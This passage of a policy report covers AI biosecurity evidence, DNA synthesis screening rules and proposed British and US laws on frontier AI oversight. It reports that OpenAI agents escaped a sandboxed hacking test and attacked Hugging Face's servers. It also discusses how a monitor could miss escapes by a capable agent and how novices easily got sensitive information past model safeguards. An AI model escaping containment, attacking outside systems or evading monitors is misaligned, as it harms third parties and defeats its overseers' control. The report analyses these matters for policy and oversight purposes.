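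People with AI also got further through tasks they didn't finish. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success. But the models often gave wrong answers when participants had to assemble DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching.

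The upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training in how to use them. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and more practised users might get more help from them. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. The trial could also overstate the danger, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would be the most direct way to resolve this uncertainty.

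In February 2026, the month the trial came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with the safeguards it uses for "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month under a similar standard, called ASL-3. Both companies have applied these safeguards as a precaution when they could not rule the danger out. The trial could not rule it out either, but it does not support any claim that 2025 models turned amateurs into competent virologists.

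### What a question benchmark can measure

Studies of digital tasks have produced much more alarming results. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on biology tasks done on a computer. The AI group did better on nearly all the tasks and beat experts on several. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The two studies are compatible if AI has made specialist knowledge much easier to acquire but laboratory skill only a little easier.

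Screen-based tests can also become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks in use no longer distinguish between models. Recent models have improved mostly on the hard tasks, which researchers think are the most relevant to real danger. A government that tracked only the average score could therefore miss these gains.

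In chemistry, Scale AI built the DualChem benchmark with CAISSI, the US government's testing centre. Scale published it after CAISSI had stopped issuing public reports of its own. DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Most earlier chemistry tests used openly harmful requests, but these questions are ambiguous, and the same answer could help a drug company or a poisoner. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they were typically about 50 per cent accurate and the best reached about 67 per cent.

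A score of 67 per cent does not measure uplift. Researchers would also need a second group answering the same questions without AI, because a model adds little if a search engine gives the same answer. The score is also hard to translate into practical success. If a procedure had ten steps and a model got each one right 67 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole procedure right about 2 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, the figure would be 60 per cent. Small gains in accuracy can therefore matter a great deal to a novice, who might miss errors that a knowledgeable user could catch.

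DualChem may be more useful as a test of safeguards. Models often recognised that a question had a dangerous use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. These are Scale's own findings, and the company sells evaluations. But officials can check the findings, and Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

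### Checking orders for DNA

Building a virus from a genetic sequence requires physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and private groups had developed software to check DNA orders by the middle of that decade.

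DNA providers do the checking themselves, comparing each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a provider finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many providers follow a procedure drawn up by an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at one such provider, writes that responsible companies lose orders to rivals that skip the checks.

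AI makes screening by comparison with known sequences less reliable. A protein's function depends on its shape, and different genetic sequences can produce proteins with much the same function. AI design tools can now propose sequences that bear little resemblance to anything found in nature. This helps drug developers, but comparing such designs with a database of natural pathogens is a poor way to tell whether they are dangerous.

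In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that existing screening tools did not reliably detect the new versions. Before publishing, they worked with the tools' makers on updates. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers never made the proteins, so they could not say how many would have been dangerous. Screening companies will probably need further updates as design tools improve.

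A more lasting solution would be to check what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. In early October, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the American standard was due to make this change on October 13, but the promised guidance had not appeared. Three weeks after that date, the White House replaced the whole framework.

### Which rules are binding

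The new American policy, issued on 5 November, requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory), only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must use screening software verified by NIST, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the screening by trying to get past it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

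The 2024 rules already made screening a condition of federal research funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* sets out, but suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. The main advance is that someone else will now check it. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much in so little time, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

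The policy's main weakness is that it depends on federal grants, so it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. An attacker is unlikely to hold a grant. The public will benefit mostly if suppliers choose to screen all customers in order to keep their federally funded ones.

In Britain, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* recommends similar checks but does not require them. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026).

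| | Instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance | Nobody |
| European Union | Screening duty in a proposed biotechnology law | Nobody until the EU adopts the law |

Two bills in Congress would go further. One, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening and record-keeping in a letter published as GEN's *Open Letter*. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

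AI companies have an obvious interest in a remedy that other firms would pay for. But major American DNA companies also support legislation, because it would stop rivals from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Since both industries are in favour, the usual objection that safety rules will ruin the regulated companies is weak here.

An American law would still leave out much of the world market. About 34 per cent of DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends adding screening to the AI talks between the American and Chinese governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about market pressure, since foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty. Market pressure could work on large exporters,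 but a small company that sells only at home would not face it.

Even meeting the campaign's own goals would leave gaps in screening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out those goals in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the novice trial. By 2030 they want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target covers only providers that screen, just meeting both would still leave about 28 per cent of providers either not screening or failing the test. Screening can make an attack harder and help investigators trace one, but governments also need defences for when it fails.

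### Britain's £165 million initiative

The British government is spending more on those defences. In October it announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. HM Treasury allocates £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million to surveillance and "medical countermeasures" such as vaccines and treatments, but does not say how much of the £65 million is for surveillance.

The lab will be an independent non-profit. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, it will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will work with the agencies responsible for human health, animal health and defence science, and help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs.

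Most of Britain's biological defences predate the initiative, and UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) lists them. They help to show where the new money fits:

| Stage | The new initiative | Existing British measures |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing an outbreak | In the lab's mission, but not its first priority | Guidance on DNA orders |
| Detecting it | The lab's detection tools and part of the £65 million | A "Biothreats Radar" used by 14 government departments and agencies; genetic analysis of patient samples and wastewater |
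| Developing vaccines and treatments | The lab's research tools and the rest of the £65 million | £606 million a year for health research that contributes to a goal of producing vaccines within 100 days |
| Caring for patients and keeping services running | No specific funding announced | A pandemic strategy backed by about £1 billion; a national exercise |

Early detection matters because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, health officials who spot an outbreak 12 days sooner face about an eighth as many cases. They can then trace contacts they could not have followed later, and vaccine developers can start earlier. But hospitals also need beds, staff and protective equipment, which the initiative does not appear to cover.

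The £165 million is small next to the £1.83 billion that Britain has promised for laboratories at Weybridge, Porton Down and Harwell. The lab will also receive up to £200 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice its public funding. Credits probably cost a company less than their advertised value, and the lab can spend them only on that company's products. OpenAI has promised access to its most capable relevant models, while Anthropic has promised access, but not specifically to its most capable models. But in June the US government made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two models, so the lab would be wise to keep its essential tools working with a model it can run itself.

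There is also a risk that the lab becomes dependent on AI developers. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford of Anthropic, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, praising the lab. Close relations with developers are useful for building defences, but they would be a problem if ministers also relied on the lab to judge whether those developers' models were too dangerous to release. The AI Security Institute is better placed to make that judgement.

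### General defences or limits on models

The case for general defences does not depend on how much AI helps an amateur. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) call another pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 "a certainty", and the government's strategy report describes recent outbreaks of Ebola-type disease, hantavirus and meningitis. If the next pandemic would otherwise cost Britain £100 billion, reducing that cost by less than 0.2 per cent would pay for the initiative. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that DNA screening was necessary but only one measure among many. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

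Restrictions on models have no such benefit in a natural outbreak, and they can hinder people trying to stop one. A team at the University of Cambridge recently produced what the British government calls the first entirely AI-designed vaccine. Researchers like these need models with strong biological skills, so a ban on such skills would impede their work. Developers can reduce this problem by giving vetted scientists fuller access than the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do for the British lab.

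The argument for restrictions is that general defences against disease act too late. Surveillance detects a pathogen only once it is spreading, and even a vaccine developed in 100 days would arrive after many people had died. These defences also do little against chemical weapons. A nerve agent can kill within minutes, does not spread from person to person, and can be made without ordering DNA. Refusals by the model are therefore more important in chemistry, but DualChem suggests that they correspond poorly to the level of danger.

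Restrictions on closed models will also weaken as open-weight models catch up, which they have recently done within several months in cyber tests. A new vaccine platform or surveillance network takes years to build, so governments need to start before the restrictions fail. It makes sense to fund general defences now and to restrict the most dangerous help while developers still can, starting with requests that have little legitimate use.

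DNA screening applies to customers whichever AI model they used, including one they downloaded, and it can catch a careless order from an honest laboratory. The trial also suggests that practical work is still a serious obstacle for novices, which is a reason to control materials as well as information. Congress could extend screening to private buyers without first settling how much uplift the newest models provide.

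## Proposals for compulsory access, proof of safety and powers to stop

Under the voluntary arrangements in Britain and the United States, a developer can refuse a test or ignore its result. In the second half of 2026, legislators in both countries proposed to change that. A House of Commons committee published a plan for a British AI safety law, and members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. All three proposals include a power to stop a model, but under very different conditions.

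### Ten gaps in British law

The Commons committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, began taking evidence on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and MPs put their evidence to executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

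Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This is evidence of restraint, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. The MPs also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds, so another developer might have released the same model.

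The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November as HC 689, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. To close them, the MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the recommendations:

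| What Britain lacks | What the committee recommends |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm | Ministers set the limits, using technical evidence from AISI |
| Legal powers of access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators "meaningful access" |
| Independent verification | The regulator can require outside checks of a developer's safety claims |
| Controls on training, testing and internal use | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
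| Safety evidence before release | Developers substantiate their claims, and reassess a system after material changes |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Developers report incidents and near misses |
| A power to stop | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment, or suspend a service |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Britain seeks international cooperation on high-risk releases |
| Clear liability | The law settles who is responsible along the supply chain and how victims get redress |
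| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees get protected channels for raising concerns |

The committee's most ambitious recommendation is the power to pause training and testing, because most existing rules apply only when a model is about to be released. The committee also recommends reassessing models after material changes, which one-off tests can miss. A jump in ability like the one between the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview should trigger a new assessment.

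Keeping the regulator separate from AISI is meant to combine the regulator's legal powers with AISI's technical expertise. It might also preserve some of developers' candour with AISI, since AISI could not fine them. But if AISI's findings could lead the regulator to block a model, developers' lawyers would soon treat AISI as part of the regulator. Parliament would have to decide which findings AISI must pass on, and developers would need to know this before sharing anything with AISI.

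The government normally replies to a select committee within two months, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027. Its earlier statements were cautious. AI minister Narayan (2026) told Byrne in September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". It has also rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

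Elsewhere in Parliament, MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights have also pressed for a law. Their *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but it lacks government support and has little chance of becoming law.

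### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte's office says the bill aims to set one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting instead of a patchwork of state rules.

The bill developed from a draft that its sponsors circulated in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft closely tracked the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill sets thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and gives the largest developers the most duties. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, commission annual outside audits and report incidents. "Very large"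 developers would also face continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations", according to the legislation-tracking service BillTrack50.

These assessments could be more demanding than the audits in Illinois. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan, but the licensed organisations would judge whether the plan does enough to reduce catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). If specific enough, these requirements would address the main weakness of the state laws, which let a company meet its legal duties with vague promises.

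The Under Secretary would also receive incident reports. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The draft set fines of up to $1 million a day.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, another tracking service, the bill defines catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Because the power covers development, it could apply to a model the company never meant to release. But officials would have to foresee a disaster on that scale, so they could not use the power for most hacks.

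As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a different approach, in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that she had not yet released the text and it was unclear whether Obernolte would support the change.

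The revised version would matter most where states have gone further than Congress. If the federal deadline for incident reports were 15 days, New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines. Developers would still have to follow several sets of rules, which Obernolte wants to avoid. Courts would also have to decide which law was stronger in cases such as a state law with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Congress could reduce these disputes by comparing the laws one duty at a time.

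### The AI Kill Switch Act and the July attack

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems. Companies would report covered incidents to the department within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

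Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford the smaller penalty for a long time. The larger penalty would cost it more than a third of its daily revenue.

The bill covers only systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. If an operator offers the system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

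Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. As currently worded, the bill probably wouldn't cover that attack. The research model behind most of the attack could not meet the revenue test, whatever its training cost, because OpenAI had never offered it to customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model also involved, came out in 2026 and so had no revenue in 2025. It would qualify only if officials treated successive models as one system, for example by counting everything OpenAI sells through ChatGPT.

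A covered incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke out during a hacking test. The department could argue that an attack on another company's servers is outside any test, even if it began during one. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still trying to pass the test. The exclusion is sensible because evaluators provoke bad behaviour all the time, and a report on each instance would be useless. Congress could still avoid those reports by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

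Even if the department won both arguments, the bill would have changed little in July. OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day, while the bill would have given it until 4 August to report it. The attack had ended a week earlier, so a shutdown order could have helped only if someone had known before then that there was a reason to issue one.

A duty to report earlier warnings might have done more, but it would need a much shorter deadline. If officials had received a report of what OpenAI found on 5 July 15 days afterwards, it would have come too late for them to question the company's decision to restart its cyber tests on 7 July.

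The British committee's plan fits the case better, because its regulator could pause dangerous testing before anyone outside the company was harmed. But a British regulator would have had little authority over tests that an American company ran in the United States.

### What proof of safety would require

The committee wants developers to back their safety claims with evidence. In other dangerous industries, companies do this with a safety case. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The operator writes the case, and the regulator must accept it before the installation can operate.

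A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A developer planning a hacking test might claim that its agents will not harm anyone outside the company. To support this, it could argue that:

1. the sandbox keeps the agents off the internet
2. a monitor will detect any agent that gets out
3. an automatic rule will stop the agent before it does damage.

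The developer would support each of these with tests, records of earlier runs and the results of attempts to defeat the safeguard. The reviewer would look for evidence against them, such as the warnings at OpenAI in May and June.

A reviewer also has to check whether the safeguards could fail together. Suppose agents escape in 1 run in 100 and the monitor misses 1 escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, 10,000 runs would produce about five undetected escapes. But an agent that is good at escaping may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor missed half of the escapes, about 50 would go undetected.

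Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, independent evaluators would examine the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. The FRONTIER Act would give much of the examination to licensed private organisations. Under either plan, someone reviewing a finished document would see mainly the evidence the developer selected. An evaluator embedded in the company could ask for the alerts and failed tests that the developer left out.

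That is a good reason to prefer embedded evaluators, and the idea is gaining support. Andy Burnham has suggested them, and an Australian parliamentary committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them. A regulator could rotate the evaluators, pay them itself and give them the right to report to it directly.

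Decisions will be hardest when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a regulator will accept a harmful action in at most 1 per cent of runs, and the developer has completed 100 runs without one. The true rate could still be 3 per cent. The developer could release the model if the regulator had to prove it dangerous, but would need about 200 more clean runs if the developer had to prove it safe.

Requiring developers to prove that a system is safe is the natural rule for severe risks, because they profit from the release and control most of the evidence. But a strict requirement could amount to a ban on the general release of much more capable systems. If AISI's November warning about current safety techniques is right, no developer could yet honestly write a convincing safety case for such a release.

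Supporters of a ban would welcome that result. A regulator with a narrower aim could let the developer make a smaller claim, for example that the model is safe for vetted customers to use without internet access. The developer could then collect more evidence before widening access. This approach would not work for open weights, because the developer could not withdraw the model if new evidence suggested it was unsafe. Inconclusive evidence should therefore count more heavily against publishing weights than against a limited release.

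### Delay and the cost of waiting

Any compulsory review will delay some models that turn out to be safe. But developers already choose to delay their own work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company was postponing the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, the Associated Press reported. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days. A review of a few weeks should therefore be tolerable, and defenders could use the model during the review under a limited release.

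Companies have a stronger complaint about unpredictable delays. A regulator could address it by setting a fixed timetable, but would then have to decide what happens if a deadline is missed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined an American framework that included a compulsory test by the federal testing centre. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up.

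The opposite rule, barring release of a model until its test is finished, would let an understaffed agency block models by being slow. A better rule might give the agency one extension, for stated reasons, and allow limited release while testing continues.

The British committee argues that safeguards would help the economy, since businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust it. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this figure doesn't show how much of the gain depends on regulation. The argument about trust is plausible, but the committee would need other evidence to show that its bill would pay for itself.

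### Thresholds that date quickly

Both American bills rely on measures that are easy to check but only loosely related to danger. If a training run at the EU's threshold costs about $14 million, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. At that rate, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million would buy about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the bill's cost test now covers roughly the same models as the state laws' threshold.

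As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set in dollars will allow more operations. If the price halved, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the Kill Switch Act would stop covering some models that it covers today. A threshold set in operations would instead apply to smaller companies over time. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act could raise that bill's thresholds, according to Trahan's summary, which does not mention a power to lower them. Raising them would benefit smaller developers, but without a power to lower them, officials could do nothing about a dangerous model that had been cheap to train.

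More seriously, the Kill Switch Act's revenue test could leave out the models that are hardest to shut down, which are those with published weights. Their developers may earn little from them, since others can run them without paying.

The British committee would instead have the authorities designate high-risk systems. This is more flexible, because they could designate a model that was cheap to train but had alarming test results. It is also less predictable, and officials would have to know enough about a new model to designate it. A combination would probably work best, with a computing threshold to identify models that need a first look, and capability tests to decide which of those models' developers have further duties.

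### Whether the state has the skills

The workload alone could overwhelm a small agency. Developers have already reached a rate of six new models every three months. If each review took a team three weeks, six reviews would take one team 18 weeks, but a quarter has only 13. Two teams could keep up on average but would fall behind when several companies released models at once. The US testing centre's small budget would pay for few reviews if they also had to stand up in court.

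Britain is better placed because it has AISI, but the new regulator would need similar people and would probably try to hire some from AISI. Employing private verifiers would ease the shortage, although many would come from the developers they were checking. Governments will need time to build this capacity whichever model they choose, which is a reason to start with a few of the most capable systems and to begin hiring before the law is ready.

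Incident reporting needs less technical skill, but officials still have to define an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that American officials have not settled which cyber incidents critical infrastructure operators must report under a 2022 law. British ministers will face the same difficulty with near misses. They could start from the American agencies' definition of a control incident, which does not require harm to outsiders.

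Companies may also be slow to report events that could lead to a fine. The Australian committee suggests barring regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, while still letting them investigate independently. This is reasonable if a company loses the protection when it reports late or leaves out something important.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

Large developers may support regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals cannot. The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by giving the heaviest duties to the largest companies. Officials may also copy the tests and frameworks those companies already use, since the companies have most of the expertise. The rules would then require little beyond what the leading developers already do.

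One test of a developer's support for regulation is whether it accepts powers that could hurt it. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Amodei's November essay proposed risk assessments, testing, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. Limits on pace would affect Anthropic's own plans, so the proposal goes beyond asking rivals to do what Anthropic already does.

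Anthropic has been less open in practice. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained to the Prime Minister that the company had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI. Some of that material may be sensitive, but a regulator could see it without publishing it. A legal right for evaluators to share unredacted findings with the regulator would be a better test of Anthropic's support than a general call for audits.

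OpenAI told Australian legislators that it would welcome compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and it did not join the industry's lobbying against the Illinois audit law. Its evidence to the British committee focused on its own restraint with GPT-6.1 Astra. A legal power to stop a model, however, would matter mostly when the company thought the model was safe and the regulator disagreed.

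The Trump administration has been warier of binding rules. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and his order on cyber tests bars using its testing provisions to create a licensing system. He might accept the FRONTIER Act more easily than a licensing law, since developers would register and only the verifiers would need a licence. But Trahan's November version would leave strong state laws in force, and Trump wants a single national policy. His Super Intelligence Force may recommend changes to the law early in 2027.

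Both bills also have little time to pass. Lieu wants the House to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth most senior post, and he will help set the chamber's agenda when they take control in January. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure and, like Trahan, wants states to be able to go further than federal law.

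### A small market and foreign developers

The British committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A developer can avoid a British duty by not offering its model in Britain. The country would then lack the model but still be exposed to attackers who used it elsewhere.

On 10 November the Australian government announced a new regulator and compulsory safety standards for frontier AI companies operating in the country, including independent evaluation and prompt incident reports. Piper Alderman reports that the parliamentary committee suggests companies training models abroad could comply through the international network of AI safety institutes. A developer could then go through one thorough evaluation that several countries accept, instead of a separate one in each.

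This would make compliance easier and refusal riskier, because a company that declined could lose several markets at once. It would also suit AISI, which already has the staff and reputation to do evaluations for others. But the countries would have to accept evidence they had not gathered themselves. The US government could also still tell American companies to withhold a model from foreigners, as it did in June, and no agreement among smaller countries could force its release to their evaluators.

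### Four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to overcome some of these limits through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Its members include both the United States and China. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may reflect organisations becoming better at noticing such attacks. He then proposed four guardrails:

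1. Humans keep control of AI at every level, can tell when it is going wrong and can intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
4. Developers build AI for the public good and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

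Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed many of those in the committee's report, and they do on reporting and verification. The guardrails are much less specific about the power to stop. Burnham said "we" must be able to intervene, which could mean a company switching off its own agent or a government overruling the company. He also left open who would decide how much risk is acceptable. 10 Downing Street lists the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill among his plans but does not mention the AI bill that the committee wants.

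Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

G20 agreements require consensus and are not legally binding, so the Compact could not by itself give evaluators a right of entry or stop a release. Trump's hostility to international guardrails makes strong wording unlikely. G20 members may be able to agree on narrower promises, such as using a common format for incident reports and accepting each other's evaluations. The United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which suggests that reporting is the easiest place to start.

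The Commons committee wants ministers to publish their G20 objectives by 18 February 2027, three months after its report, and to name a minister responsible for each part of the negotiations. It also wants them to consider a binding treaty, and has asked for evidence on a global convention. But it warned ministers not to let the search for an international agreement delay safeguards at home. The G20 summit is almost a year away, which is longer than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks.
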